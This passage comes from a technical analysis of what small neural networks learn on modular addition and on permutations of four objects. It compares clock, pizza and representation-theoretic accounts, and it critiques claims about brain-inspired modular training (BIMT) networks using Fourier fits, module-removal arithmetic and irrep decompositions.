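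(2/π)² ÷ (1/2) = 8/π² = 0.81.

A fit of 80% for the clock formula is therefore no evidence for the clock over the pizza. The formula explained 75% in the constant-attention network, slightly less than it would in a pure pizza network. Adding the pizza formula to the fit is more informative, because for pure pizza logits it explains the 19% that the clock formula misses.

A poor fit isn't conclusive either. In the ordinary networks that *Grokking Can Be Steered* trained on addition modulo 31, the clock terms explained only 57% of the variance. Yet a formula made from these terms, fitted only on the training pairs, gave the right answer for every held-out pair. The unexplained part had a correlation of only 0.235 between networks with different initial weights, so there was little sign of a second algorithm that they all shared. We should expect a similar shortfall on permutations. A permuted-vector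 circuit for the tetrahedron irrep, with its corners at heights 3, 1, −1 and −3, always gives the right answer, but the tetrahedron character explains only 64% of the variance in its scores.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues devised two measures of whether a network's performance depends on particular frequencies. Both start from a Fourier transform of the logits over a and b. For the restricted loss, they keep only the constant and the products of a wave in a with a wave in b at the same main frequency. For the excluded loss, they remove only the main frequencies and measure the loss on the training data. A network that relies on those frequencies should have a low restricted loss and a high excluded loss. A network that has memorized its training data should show the opposite, because memorized answers are spread over the whole spectrum.

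Both measures use only the logits, so they don't depend on the arrangement of the neurons. They are good tests of which frequencies matter but not of how the network uses them. The restriction removes the dependence on a − b from pizza logits and leaves the clock formula at 2/π, or 64%, of its original strength. A pizza network would therefore pass the test as easily as a clock network.

A control with random frequencies also helps, especially for small p. *Grokking Can Be Steered* filtered the input weights of its ordinary networks, which had only 15 possible frequencies:

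| Change to the input weights | Accuracy with the six strongest frequencies | Accuracy with six random frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Keep only these six | 86% | 40% |
| Remove these six | 19% | 62% |

The random column shows that removing any six of the 15 frequencies does considerable damage, so the drop to 19% is not entirely due to which six were removed.

When we compare training methods, we should also report accuracy or the relative change in loss. An L1 penalty keeps weights small, which tends to shrink the logits and raise the loss even when the algorithm is the same.

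### Distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity

Zhong and colleagues introduced two statistics to separate the clock from the pizza. Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the correct answer depends on a − b. For each value of a − b, they take the standard deviation of the correct logit over all pairs with that difference. They average these deviations and divide by the standard deviation over all pairs:

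distance irrelevance = average deviation at a fixed a − b ÷ deviation over all pairs.

In a pizza network, the correct logit is nearly constant once a − b is fixed, so the result is close to 0. Their constant-attention network scored 0.17 and their standard transformer 0.85. They describe values below 0.4 as typical of the pizza and values above 0.4 as typical of the clock, but used a threshold of 0.6 to classify their training runs.

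A perfect clock network would give every correct answer the same logit, so both deviations would be zero. A high score therefore means only that the remaining variation depends little on a − b. The score also depends on the number of frequencies. In a pizza network, the correct logit is a sum of one factor per frequency, and the variations in these factors partly average out. The logit's standard deviation is about 48% of its mean with one frequency, 28% with three and 15% with ten. With more frequencies, other variation can more easily mask the logit's dependence on a − b. An L1 penalty could therefore change the score by removing frequencies, even if the network uses the remaining ones in the same way.

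Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. Zhong and colleagues compute the gradient of the logit with respect to each embedding, take the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and average over 100 random choices of a, b and c. The score is 100% if the gradients always point in the same direction, as they do when the network simply adds the two embeddings. The constant-attention network scored 99.37% and the standard transformer 33.36%. Rotating the embedding rotates both gradients equally, so the angle between them doesn't change.

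Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as evidence for the pizza algorithm, and high gradient symmetricity as evidence against the clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity over all 59³ combinations and found that neither statistic always separated the two kinds of transformer. The most extreme scores came from two networks without attention. The one that adds the embeddings scored like a pizza network, and the one that concatenates them scored like a clock network. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues suggest that the statistics may only detect whether each hidden neuron receives its waves in a and b with the same phase.

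Liu and colleagues' networks also join the two embeddings side by side, so we should expect a clock-like score from them with or without a penalty. The networks in *Grokking Can Be Steered* receive their inputs the same way, and all of them had a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990.

We can examine the hidden neurons directly by checking whether the inputs to the first-layer neurons of one frequency form a disc or a torus. In the network that joined its embeddings, four dimensions each explained about 25% of the variance, as expected for a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also counted holes, since a disc has none, a circle has one loop and a torus has two loops around an enclosed space. The count can miss a small hole, and every apparent disc in the logits that they checked by hand was really a ring with a small hole. Even so, checking the shape is the best of these tests for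 addition at the level of intermediate quantities, because it doesn't depend on how the network divides the computation among its neurons.

### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Wu and colleagues used a stricter test on networks that compose permutations. If an explanation is correct, it should let us prove that the network is accurate without running it on every input. Their program works in four steps:

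1. From the trained weights and the explanation, it builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the smallest margin of the idealized network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's logits can differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must get all of these pairs right.

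The permuted-vector explanation makes the second step fast because it gives every pair the same margin, so a single run is enough. On S5, the program took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds to check every product. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. Most of the other bounds were close to zero, and the average across all 100 was 50.4%. A program based only on the coset explanation proved nothing about any of the networks.

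A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, because leaving out something important would make the gap between the real and idealized networks too large. A low bound is much weaker evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues note that their coset program may have made unnecessarily pessimistic assumptions, and that the coset explanation describes real patterns despite its bound of zero. The proofs were also a stricter test than checks on single neurons. In all the networks, the neurons belonged to single irreps and were constant on cosets, but the full explanation held for only about half of the networks.

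We could conclude little from one length-penalized network failing the test, since many ordinary networks fail it too. We would also have to change the program before using it on such a network. It was written for networks with one hidden layer and separate embeddings for a and b, but Liu and colleagues used two hidden layers and one shared embedding.

### How similar are two ordinary networks?

To interpret any of these scores, we need to know how much ordinary networks differ from each other. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, the logits of ordinary networks that differed only in their initial weights had an average correlation of 0.446. A correlation of 0.45 between a length-penalized network and an ordinary one would therefore not show that they used different algorithms, because two ordinary networks correlate about as weakly.

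For addition modulo 59, even this comparison could fail, because Clock logits at different frequencies are uncorrelated. Two networks that each choose three of the 29 frequencies at random would have an average correlation of only about 0.10, although they follow the same steps. Chughtai and colleagues doubt that general measures of similarity between hidden layers capture what we want, since networks may learn similar features in different ways. It is safer to fit the same formulas to each network, using that network's own frequencies, and compare how well they fit.

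### A matched experiment

We could test the two claims by training networks that differ only in their penalty, all with the architecture that Liu and colleagues used. For every random seed, we would train three copies from the same initial weights on the same part of the table, one with weight decay, one with L1 and one with BIMT. We need the L1 network to separate the effect of sparsity from that of distance.

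Liu and colleagues' runs came close to this design, but their baseline networks were trained with no penalty instead of weight decay, and they compared the networks only by accuracy and modularity. Their runs usually took minutes on a laptop processor and never more than two hours, so computing power is not an obstacle.

A fourth condition needs no further training. We would rotate each weight-decay network's embedding and reorder its neurons to make the length penalty as small as possible without changing the network's function. This would show how much of the tidiness comes from layout alone.

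| Test | If BIMT only makes the algorithm readable | If BIMT finds a different solution |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of the embedding | Sparse for all three penalties | Sparse for weight decay but not for BIMT, or made of different kinds of irreps |
| Logit fit | The same formula fits best for all three | BIMT logits need another formula, and the unexplained part is similar across seeds |
| Restricted and excluded loss | Accuracy depends on a few frequencies or irreps in every network | BIMT networks stay accurate without them |
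| Distance irrelevance and gradient symmetricity (addition) | BIMT scores fall within the range for weight decay | They fall outside it, even for networks with the same number of frequencies |
| Shape of the first-layer inputs (addition) | A torus for all three | Another shape for BIMT |
| Proof of accuracy (permutations) | The permuted-vector explanation works about equally often | It rarely works for BIMT, and another explanation gives high bounds |
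| Rearranged weight-decay network | Almost as modular as the BIMT network | Much less modular |

The test in the last row is the least decisive. A rearranged network could compute the same intermediate quantities and still remain tangled because its hidden neurons divide the computation differently. The logit fit and the shape of the first-layer inputs are the most informative tests for addition, and the proof of accuracy is the most informative for permutations.

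Five seeds might be too few. If the permuted-vector explanation fails for half of the weight-decay networks, and BIMT networks have the same failure rate, it would fail for all five BIMT networks about 3% of the time and for at least four of them about 19% of the time. Twenty or more seeds would give a much clearer comparison.

The results might also fall between the two columns. L1 favours fewer frequencies, so the BIMT networks might follow the same steps as the others but use three circles instead of five or six. Their margins would probably be smaller, and they would depend more on each circle. By the standard used here, this would be the same algorithm with different settings. If the L1 networks changed in the same way, sparsity would be enough to explain the difference, and distance would have affected only the layout.

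## What do length-penalized networks learn on modular addition?

Liu and colleagues did not run this matched experiment. Their direct evidence on addition comes from one BIMT-trained network that they examined closely and from wiring diagrams of several others.

### The trained network

The network had two hidden layers and 32 embedding coordinates for each number modulo 59. It reached 100% accuracy after 20,000 steps of training on 80% of the addition table, with the length penalty at its strongest for the middle 10,000 steps.

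The wiring diagram looks like a tree with three roots, which Liu and colleagues call modules A, B and C. Plotting the 59 numbers by their values on the embedding neurons of module A gives a circle in two dimensions, and module B gives another. Module C gives a three-dimensional curve that they call a bow tie. If these plots show every coordinate that the modules read, the network uses only seven of its 32 embedding coordinates. The shapes appear without rotating the neuron axes, as expected from an L1 penalty when the hidden neurons mostly read one frequency each.

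Liu and colleagues then removed one module at a time and measured the accuracy of what remained.

| Module removed | Accuracy | Correct sums out of 3,481 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3,481 |
| A | 15.25% | 531 |
| B | 29.33% | 1,021 |
| C | 33.67% | 1,172 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. An accuracy of 15.25% doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers on the roughly 700 held-out sums, so the accuracies probably cover the full addition table. Random guessing would give 1.7%.

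### How well it matches the Fourier algorithm

| Step | Ordinary networks | The BIMT network |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Circles at a few frequencies, usually visible only after rotating the axes | Two circles and a bow tie, each on its own neurons |
| Number of frequencies | Often between three and seven | Three modules |
| Hidden neurons | Most handle one frequency | Three separate branches |
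| Combining a and b | Sums of waves pass through a nonlinear function | Not measured |
| Logits | Waves in a + b − c | Not measured |

The circles are the strongest match. A circle on two neurons is what the cosine and sine of a single frequency would produce, provided that consecutive numbers are always separated by the same angle.

An ordinary network can also contain separate branches, but they may not be visible until its weights are rotated. Zhong and colleagues analyzed an ordinary network that also worked modulo 59 and had two hidden layers, but added the two embeddings instead of concatenating them. After they rotated its embedding and output weights to their principal components, nearly every hidden neuron contributed to only one circle, and the circles barely interfered with one another. One circle had 44 hidden neurons of its own.

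The second hidden layer of the network Zhong and colleagues tested was almost linear. When they removed its ReLU, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell slightly. We don't know whether the second layer of the BIMT network is also nearly linear, and the answer affects how to interpret the module removals.

### The bow tie

If θ is the angle of a number at some frequency, plotting cos θ horizontally and sin 2θ vertically gives a bow tie. The vertical coordinate has twice the frequency, so it rises and falls twice as θ makes one full turn. The curve passes through the centre at 90 and 270 degrees, forming a loop on each side. Adding sin θ as a third coordinate separates those two points, and the curve becomes the rim of a saddle, which still looks like a bow tie from the side. Shifting the phase of sin 2θ rotates the saddle about its vertical axis.

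On this reading, module C contains an ordinary circle on two neurons and a wave at twice the frequency on the third. (L1 may also have mixed the three coordinates.) Nobody has tested this reading, but ordinary networks have shown similar patterns. Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network had a companion circle for each of its three main circles, with frequencies in a two-to-one ratio. The hidden neurons that Yip and colleagues examined also often had a weaker wave at twice their main frequency.

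The doubled wave could be useful. Adding its values for a and b gives

cos(2wa) + cos(2wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b)).

This contains a wave in a + b at the original frequency, which the network gets by adding, without a nonlinear step. The wave is strong when a and b are opposite on the main circle, where the pizza algorithm is weakest. However, one extra neuron supplies only the cosine of the summed angle. The sine would need another neuron, so module C could make only half of this correction.

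The ReLU can add extra frequencies, but apparently not this one. In networks with one hidden layer, He and colleagues found that neurons starting with a single frequency picked up small amounts of three and five times that frequency in their incoming weights. Doubled frequencies appeared only in the outgoing weights. A tripled frequency would give the rim three peaks instead of two. The networks in these experiments had no learned embedding, so the results are only weak evidence about where module C's shape comes from.

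A Fourier transform of module C's three coordinates would test this reading. If the reading is right, nearly all the variation should lie at two of the 29 frequencies, one of them double the other modulo 59. Two frequencies chosen at random have this relation only 7% of the time.

Even if the reading is wrong, the bow tie is poor evidence that BIMT found a new algorithm. Many of the ordinary transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had embeddings that resembled three-dimensional Lissajous curves. Among their networks with one hidden layer, those that joined the two embeddings, as the BIMT network does, were more likely to have non-circular embeddings than similar networks that added them.

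### Do the modules vote?

After removing modules from the network, Liu and colleagues conclude that the modules cooperate in a way "similar to majority voting for error correction". The results show that the network needs all three modules, but they contradict a majority vote in the usual sense.

Suppose each module votes for one answer, and an answer needs two votes to win. The full network gets every sum right, so at most one module can be wrong on any sum. If A, B and C are wrong on shares eA, eB and eC of the table, these shares add up to at most 1. Removing A causes errors only where B or C is wrong, so the remaining accuracy is at least 1 − eB − eC, even if the network loses every tie. The same argument applies to the other two removals, and the three accuracies must add up to at least

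3 − 2(eA + eB + eC) ≥ 1.

They should therefore total at least 100%, but they total only 78.25%. If a coin toss settled the ties, the total would have to be at least 200%.

The BIMT modules could still vote in the looser sense that He and colleagues use for neurons, where each one scores all 59 candidates and the network outputs the candidate with the highest total. The Fourier algorithm combines its frequencies in the same way.

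But the ideal Fourier algorithm would still get every sum right after losing a frequency. Each frequency gives its highest score to the right answer, so removing one only shrinks the margin. In the earlier example with frequencies 1, 4 and 16, removing any one cuts the margin from 1.12 to between 0.09 and 0.23. The actual drop in accuracy to 15–34% therefore shows that the modules are not complete, accurate adders that work independently. They still carry a lot of information, since even the lowest accuracy is nine times that of guessing.

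The results seem closer to the approximate Chinese Remainder account of McCracken and colleagues, in which each frequency only narrows the answer to a shortlist of plausible candidates. An accuracy of 33.67% is about what random choice among three candidates would give, and 15.25% corresponds to between six and seven. Removing a module may therefore leave a few candidates that the other two modules can't reliably separate.

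### Why one removal does so much damage

Imprecise features are one possible explanation. For p = 59, a standard bound on the shortest vector in a two-dimensional lattice implies that no pair of equally strong frequencies can have a margin above 0.39, where 1 is the highest score a single frequency can give. With five hidden neurons per frequency, the numerical integration that Yip and colleagues describe has an error of about 0.1, which is harmless when the margin is 1.12 but can change the answer when the margin is 0.09. A sparse network might tolerate imprecise features because three modules together give a large enough margin. Its second hidden layer could also erase small differences between close candidates, as long as another module separates them.

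Experiments with fewer frequencies support this explanation. He and colleagues built idealized networks modulo 23 with exact waves and a fixed number of neurons. The average loss was 0.029 with four frequencies, 0.60 with two and 1.64 with one, although every wave still peaked at the right answer. Trained networks have less exact waves, so they also lose accuracy when they have fewer frequencies. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that ordinary networks modulo 31 kept 57% accuracy with only their four strongest input frequencies and 23% with two. The BIMT network with two modules left had accuracy in the same range as that 23%.

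The same networks still got 83% of the sums right without their two strongest frequencies. They needed between six and seven frequencies, on average, to recover 95% of their full accuracy, so they had more frequencies left after the removal than the BIMT network did. BIMT may have made its network fragile just by leaving it with fewer frequencies. This comparison is rough because the modulus and the method of removal were different.

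Weak pairs are another possible explanation. Networks that join their embeddings can avoid the pizza algorithm's trouble with nearly opposite numbers, but only if they have enough hidden neurons with evenly spread phases, and a sparse network may have too few. The 531 sums that remain correct without A fit this explanation, because 531 is 9 × 59, the count we would see if the network were right for nine values of a − b and wrong for all the others. But nine values of a + b would give the same count. The counts for B and C are not multiples of 59, and there is about a 5% chance that at least one of three counts would be a multiple of 59 by coincidence.

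Weak pairs probably can't explain the whole drop. A single circle from Zhong and colleagues' constant-attention network gave 32.8% accuracy, and the BIMT network with two modules is barely more accurate than that, if at all.

Setting a hidden neuron to zero may also disturb the later layers, because its average output is usually not zero and later neurons may rely on that constant. In a sparse network, these constants may not cancel across neurons. *Grokking Can Be Steered* reports that in some of its networks, 20 to 50 neurons were active on every input and added the same amount to all the logits. Setting them to zero seemed to have a large effect on the logits, but replacing them with their average output changed accuracy by at most 0.003.

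These explanations predict different errors, and more than one could be true.

| Explanation | Expected errors after a removal | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Imprecise features | The wrong answers are close to the right one on both remaining circles | Replace the remaining modules' scores with exact waves. Accuracy should return to 100% |
| Weak pairs | Errors cluster at certain values of a − b | Plot accuracy against a − b |
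| Disturbed later layers | The network favours the same few answers for many sums | Replace the module's output with its average instead of zero. Accuracy should recover |

Switching the modules on and off in all eight combinations would also test whether their scores add up. If they do, module A should contribute the same amount to each logit whether or not B and C are present. If its contribution changes, the second hidden layer must be combining the modules in some other way, and we can't infer from the removals how well each module works alone.

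### Three neurons feeding one

Liu and colleagues noticed a pattern that appears many times in their wiring diagrams, where three neurons in the first hidden layer connect to one neuron in the second. They don't explain it, but a short calculation suggests what it could do.

Suppose the three neurons read the same circle and receive

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb − φ), with φ = 0, 120 and 240 degrees.

Each input can be rewritten as

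2 cos(w(a − b)/2 + φ) × cos(w(a + b)/2).

If the second-layer neuron adds the three outputs with equal weights, the linear halves of the ReLUs cancel because their phases are evenly spaced, and only the absolute values remain:

|cos(w(a + b)/2)| × Σ |cos(w(a − b)/2 + φ)|.

The sum over the three phases always lies between 1.73 and 2, so the second-layer neuron receives a quantity that depends almost entirely on a + b. Other starting phases would move the peak of this quantity to any chosen answer. Three is the smallest number of neurons that works this well. With two, the inputs cancel only if the phases are 180 degrees apart, and then the factor that depends on a − b falls almost to zero for some pairs, as in the pizza algorithm.

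This doesn't depend much on the activation function. Liu and colleagues used the SiLU, a smooth function similar to the ReLU, for their formula-fitting networks, but they don't specify the function for this task. The SiLU of x is x/2 plus a part that is the same for x and −x. The x/2 terms cancel as before. For small inputs the remaining part is close to x²/4, and the three squares add up to a constant plus a multiple of cos(w(a + b)), so the sum doesn't depend on a − b.

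If this explanation is right, the incoming phases in each group of three should be about 120 degrees apart and turn in opposite directions for a and b. The group would then be a very compact version of the mechanism in ordinary networks. If the phases don't follow this pattern, the network probably combines a and b in some other way.

### Other seeds and tiny perturbations

Liu and colleagues also trained the network from other random seeds, and from the same initial weights with a little noise added. Even the smallest noise, with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶, considerably changed the connections between the second hidden layer and the outputs, although the modules mostly stayed in the same places. Different seeds changed the diagrams more, but the networks were still shaped like trees. Liu and colleagues conjecture that training has many branching points, where a tiny difference can lead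 to another solution.

Some of these changes may affect only the layout. BIMT checks at regular intervals whether to swap two neurons, and when the choice is close, a very small difference in the weights can change the result. The 59 outputs can also swap places, so two networks that compute the same function may have last layers that look very different. Larger differences between seeds are also normal in ordinary networks, where the initial weights largely determine which frequencies the network ends up using. Comparing the frequencies across runs would show how much of the variation is in the layout and how much in the computation.

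The number of modules was odd in most runs. This is weak evidence for majority voting, though Liu and colleagues take it as further support. An odd number of voters prevents ties when there are two candidates and each voter has one vote. With 59 candidates and graded scores, exact ties almost never happen, so four modules would work as well as three or five. We would also expect about half of the runs to have an odd number by chance.

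### The missing measurements

Liu and colleagues don't report the frequencies of the two circles, although the order of the numbers around each circle would reveal them, and they don't fit the clock or pizza formula to the logits. Nanda and colleagues did both analyses on their transformer, and those results are the main reason to believe that it adds angles. For the BIMT network, we have clear evidence about the embedding but only indirect evidence about everything after it.

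These checks would take little work because the public code repository for the experiments, KindXiaoming's *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*, has a separate notebook for modular addition.

The most important gap is that Liu and colleagues show no embeddings, circuits or module removals on this task for the networks trained with no penalty or with plain L1. An L1 network might also have three circles on single neurons and fail just as badly when one is removed. Sparsity would then explain both the readable embedding and the fragility, and the length penalty would have done little more than arrange the neurons into a tree.

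## What does the length-penalized network learn on the permutations of four objects?

Liu and colleagues give two descriptions of their permutation network that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, they report nine active embedding neurons and say that this number agrees exactly with the account of Chughtai and colleagues, because S4 has a representation by 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries each. In an appendix, they try to reproduce the nine neurons from those entries, and the best fit leaves 56% of the embedding unexplained. Some calculations that they don't make, all short enough to do by hand, suggest that the agreement is a coincidence and that the poor fit rules out less than it seems to.

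### The nine neurons

The network has the same design and training schedule as the one for addition. Of its 32 embedding neurons, 23 are inactive. Neuron 22 gives the sign of the permutation. The other eight active neurons take values close to +1, −1 or 0 when we rescale each one so that its largest absolute value is 1. Liu and colleagues say these eight correspond to subgroups or cosets.

Liu and colleagues show the patterns by marking the nonzero values on a Cayley graph, which has a dot for each permutation and arrows that show the effect of composing with a fixed permutation. The red arrows stand for a cycle through all four objects, so following four of them leads back to the start. They form six squares, each a coset of the subgroup made up of the four-cycle's powers. The blue arrows stand for a three-cycle and form triangles.

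| Neurons | Pattern on the 24 permutations |
|---|---|
| 22 | +1 on even permutations, −1 on odd ones |
| 14 | +1 on the inner square of the diagram, −1 on the outer square, 0 elsewhere |
| 15 | +1 on an inner octagon, −1 on an outer octagon, 0 elsewhere |
| 8 and 10 | Moving the pattern of neuron 8 along the blue arrows gives neuron 10 |
| 11, 12, 13 and 16 | Similar to one another, up to translations and rotations |

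We can use the last two rows to work out which neurons have the same share of each irrep. Moving a pattern along the blue arrows means composing every permutation with the same three-cycle. This never moves anything from one irrep to another, so neurons 8 and 10 must have the same share of each. The same is true of the group of four neurons if the translations and rotations also amount to composing with fixed permutations. We would need to analyse only about five different patterns to know which irreps the whole embedding uses.

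### Nine neurons and nine entries

The nine neurons cannot match the nine entries of the 3 × 3 matrices one to one, because one neuron represents the sign, which leaves only eight for the entries. The sign is a separate irrep, and its values are orthogonal to every entry of the matrices, so no linear combination of those entries can produce it. The ordinary network on S5 that Chughtai and colleagues analysed contained the sign and all the entries of the standard irrep. The same pattern on S4 would need 1 + 9 = 10 neurons.

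No other set of complete irreps that includes the sign gives nine functions either. The five irreps of S4 contribute 1, 1, 4, 9 and 9 functions. The sign contributes one, so the others must contribute eight, and no selection from 1, 4, 9 and 9 adds up to eight.

But a network might not need a complete irrep. In the formula of Wu and colleagues, each hidden neuron receives u · ρ(a)v from the first permutation and v · ρ(b)u′ from the second, with the same vector v in every neuron. For a three-dimensional irrep, the inputs from each permutation span a three-dimensional space of functions, and both spaces contain the function v · ρ(g)v. The BIMT network uses one embedding table for both permutations, so it could run this circuit with 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 embedding neurons, or six if it also encodes the permutation's sign.

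We should therefore expect six to ten neurons, depending on the version of the algorithm. Several numbers fall within that range, so a count of nine is weak evidence for any explanation.

### What the 56% measures

In the appendix, Liu and colleagues compare the embedding with the tetrahedron irrep. Let Eᵢ be the list of nine embedding values for permutation i, and let Tᵢ be its tetrahedron matrix. They look for a 3 × 3 matrix A and a 9 × 9 matrix V that minimize

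Σ |Eᵢ − V vec(A Tᵢ A⁻¹)|² ÷ Σ |Eᵢ|²,

where vec writes the nine entries of a matrix as a list, and both sums run over the 24 permutations. The lowest value they find is 0.56, from each of 100 random starting points. They conclude that the embedding is not a linear transformation of the representation and that "at least some extent of non-linearity is at play".

The matrix A doesn't affect the result, because every entry of A Tᵢ A⁻¹ is a linear combination of the entries of Tᵢ, and V can already form any such combination. Without A, the fit is an ordinary linear regression of each embedding neuron on nine fixed functions, which explains why all 100 starts gave the same value. The best linear fit is the part of the embedding that lies in the tetrahedron's block, so the value shows how the embedding's squared size divides between the tetrahedron irrep and the other four irreps. The tetrahedron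 irrep accounts for 44%, and the other four account for 56%.

No part of the sign neuron can lie inside the tetrahedron block, so some of the embedding must lie outside it. The test therefore rejects the hypothesis that the embedding contains only the tetrahedron irrep, which we could already reject by looking at neuron 22. The test doesn't reject the hypothesis that the embedding contains several irreps.

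It also doesn't show nonlinearity in any sense that separates the two. Every function on S4 is a linear combination of entries from the five irreps, so any nonlinear function of the tetrahedron matrices is also a linear function of the five irreps together. For example, the sign is the determinant of the tetrahedron matrix, which is a sum of products of entries, but it is also an irrep.

The 44% is not strong evidence for the tetrahedron irrep either. Nine neurons with random values would have an average of 37.5% of their squared size in this block, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The embedding is clearly not random, because its values are so close to +1, −1 and 0, but one could hardly tell that from its fit to this irrep alone.

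### How sparse can one representation be?

Liu and colleagues suspect that no single faithful representation could be as sparse as the learned embedding, so they conjecture that the network combines several sparse representations into an even sparser one.

To measure sparsity, they divide the absolute values of all 9 × 24 = 216 numbers in the embedding by their total, so that the results add up to 1. They then compute the entropy S of these results in bits and define the effective dimension as 2 to the power S. If all the nonzero numbers in the embedding are equal in size, the effective dimension is the number of nonzero ones. The learned embedding has an effective dimension of about 80.

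For comparison, they wrote the tetrahedron irrep in three coordinate systems, each given by the positions of the tetrahedron's four corners. The effective dimensions were about 120, 108 and 153, all well above 80. But the result depends on the coordinates, and a better choice is available. We can place the corners at

1: (1, 1, 1), 2: (1, −1, −1), 3: (−1, 1, −1), 4: (−1, −1, 1).

The three axes now pass through the midpoints of opposite edges. Every permutation of the corners rearranges the axes and may reverse some of them, so its matrix has exactly one nonzero entry, +1 or −1, in each row and column. The 24 matrices contain 24 × 3 = 72 nonzero entries of equal size, and the effective dimension is 72.

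The same count reproduces two of the published values. In the second coordinate system, three corners lie along the negative axes and the fourth is at (1, 1, 1). The six permutations that fix the fourth corner only rearrange the axes, so each of their matrices has three nonzero entries. The other 18 matrices have five each, with three in one column and one in each of the other two. Each nonzero entry has size 1, so the total is 6 × 3 + 18 × 5 = 108. In the first coordinate system, the three columns contain 36, 48 and 36 nonzero entries across the 24 matrices, for a total of 120.

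The coordinate system with an effective dimension of 153 is more surprising. Its corners also form a regular tetrahedron, so rotating and rescaling it gives the corners listed above. Rotation alone reduces the effective dimension from 153 to 72 without changing the representation. No coordinates could give fewer than 72 nonzero entries, because an invertible 3 × 3 matrix has at least one nonzero entry in every row.

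A single faithful representation can therefore be sparser than the learned embedding, so sparsity is no reason to think that the network combines several, though it might do so for other reasons. An L1 penalty on the embedding would also tend to favour coordinates like these. A network using Wu and colleagues' five functions instead of nine entries would need fewer neurons, but these functions would be nonzero on nearly all permutations, giving about 5 × 24 = 120 nonzero values.

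### One entry worked out by hand

The same coordinates show why Liu and colleagues saw cosets in the embedding. The top left entry of the matrix for a permutation g is the x-coordinate of the point to which g sends (1, 0, 0). Since (1, 0, 0) is the midpoint of corners 1 and 2, g sends it to the midpoint of the corners where 1 and 2 end up. Corners 1 and 2 have x = 1 and corners 3 and 4 have x = −1, so the entry must be 1, 0 or −1.

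| Where g sends the pair {1, 2} | Permutations | Value of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| To {1, 2} | Identity, exchange of 1 and 2, exchange of 3 and 4, both exchanges | +1 |
| To {3, 4} | Two double exchanges and two four-cycles | −1 |
| To one corner from each pair | The other 16 | 0 |

The four permutations in the first row form a subgroup, and those in the second row form one of its cosets. The other eight entries follow the same pattern, with +1 on one coset of a four-element subgroup, −1 on another and 0 elsewhere. In these coordinates, each entry of the irrep is therefore also a coset feature. Any neuron that holds such an entry belongs to one irrep and is constant on cosets, as Wu and colleagues found for neurons in ordinary networks.

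This suggests a looser version of the main text's claim: the nine neurons would be the permutation's sign and eight of the nine matrix entries. Eight entries are enough to identify the permutation. The missing entry is 0 if its row already has a nonzero entry. Otherwise it is +1 or −1, whichever makes the product of the three nonzero entries +1, as it always is.

The published numbers almost fit this version. The sign neuron has 24 nonzero values and the eight entries have 64 in total. If all these values were equal in size, 24/88 = 27% of the embedding would lie outside the tetrahedron block, about half the measured 56%. But the plots are rescaled, so they don't show the neurons' actual sizes. If the sign neuron's values were 1.84 times as large as the others, the share outside the block would be 56% and the effective dimension would be 84, close to the reported 80.

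Neuron 14 contradicts it, however. Its +1 and −1 values lie on red squares, which are cosets of the subgroup generated by a four-cycle. In the tetrahedron irrep, a four-cycle acts as a quarter turn combined with a reflection that reverses the axis of the turn. The matrices of its four powers, including the identity, sum to zero, because the entries for the axis add to 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 = 0 and the four rotations in the plane also cancel. Any function constant on these cosets is therefore orthogonal to every entry of the tetrahedron irrep, so neuron 14 contributes nothing to the block that Liu and colleagues fitted.

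It fits the cube irrep instead. In that irrep, a four-cycle is a plain quarter turn, which leaves its axis in place. The six red squares correspond to the cube's six faces, and the blue arrows from each square lead only to the four neighbouring faces. The inner and outer squares of the diagram are probably opposite faces, since they are as far apart as possible. If so, neuron 14 is exactly one entry of the cube irrep. If they are neighbouring faces, half of the neuron belongs to the cube irrep and half to the triangle irrep.

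Neuron 15 probably has no tetrahedron share either. Liu and colleagues describe it, like neuron 14, as closed under the red arrows. If each of its octagons consists of whole red squares, the argument for neuron 14 applies unchanged. If the octagons are instead the two rings between the inner and outer squares, which is how this graph is often drawn, neuron 15 is the sum of two entries of the cube irrep, from the same row as neuron 14, so its overlap with the tetrahedron irrep is again zero.

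Besides the sign, the embedding therefore contains the tetrahedron irrep, which makes up 44% of it, and the cube irrep. The triangle irrep may also be present.

### Neurons that look alike but use different irreps

A plot of the embedding values can't replace this kind of calculation. S4 has three types of four-element subgroups. For each type, a neuron can be +1 on one coset, −1 on another and 0 on the remaining 16 permutations. All such neurons have eight nonzero values, but their shares of the irreps differ between types.

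| Subgroup | Where the −1 values lie | Sign | Triangle | Tetrahedron | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity, two separate exchanges, and both together | Opposite coset | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| The same | Any other coset | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A four-cycle and its powers | Opposite coset | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The same | Any other coset | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Identity and the three double exchanges | Coset of the same sign | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
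| The same | Coset of the opposite sign | 33% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

For the first two types, the six cosets correspond to the six directions along the axes, and opposite cosets correspond to opposite directions. The third subgroup's cosets have no opposites, but each contains only even or only odd permutations.

The rows with a 50% share matter most for comparing the two kinds of network. A neuron in these rows is perfectly constant on cosets but split equally between two irreps. It fits Stander and colleagues' coset account, as restated by Wu and colleagues, but lacks the second property of hidden neurons in ordinary networks. Both types of neuron fit Liu and colleagues' description of neurons as corresponding to subgroups or cosets.

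### Would an ordinary network mix irreps?

A network with several irreps can still be using the representation algorithm, because the algorithm allows a sum over irreps. The character table of S4 shows why a network might use such a sum. Suppose the network scores each candidate c with the character of abc⁻¹ in each irrep, as Chughtai and colleagues propose, and adds these scores with equal weight.

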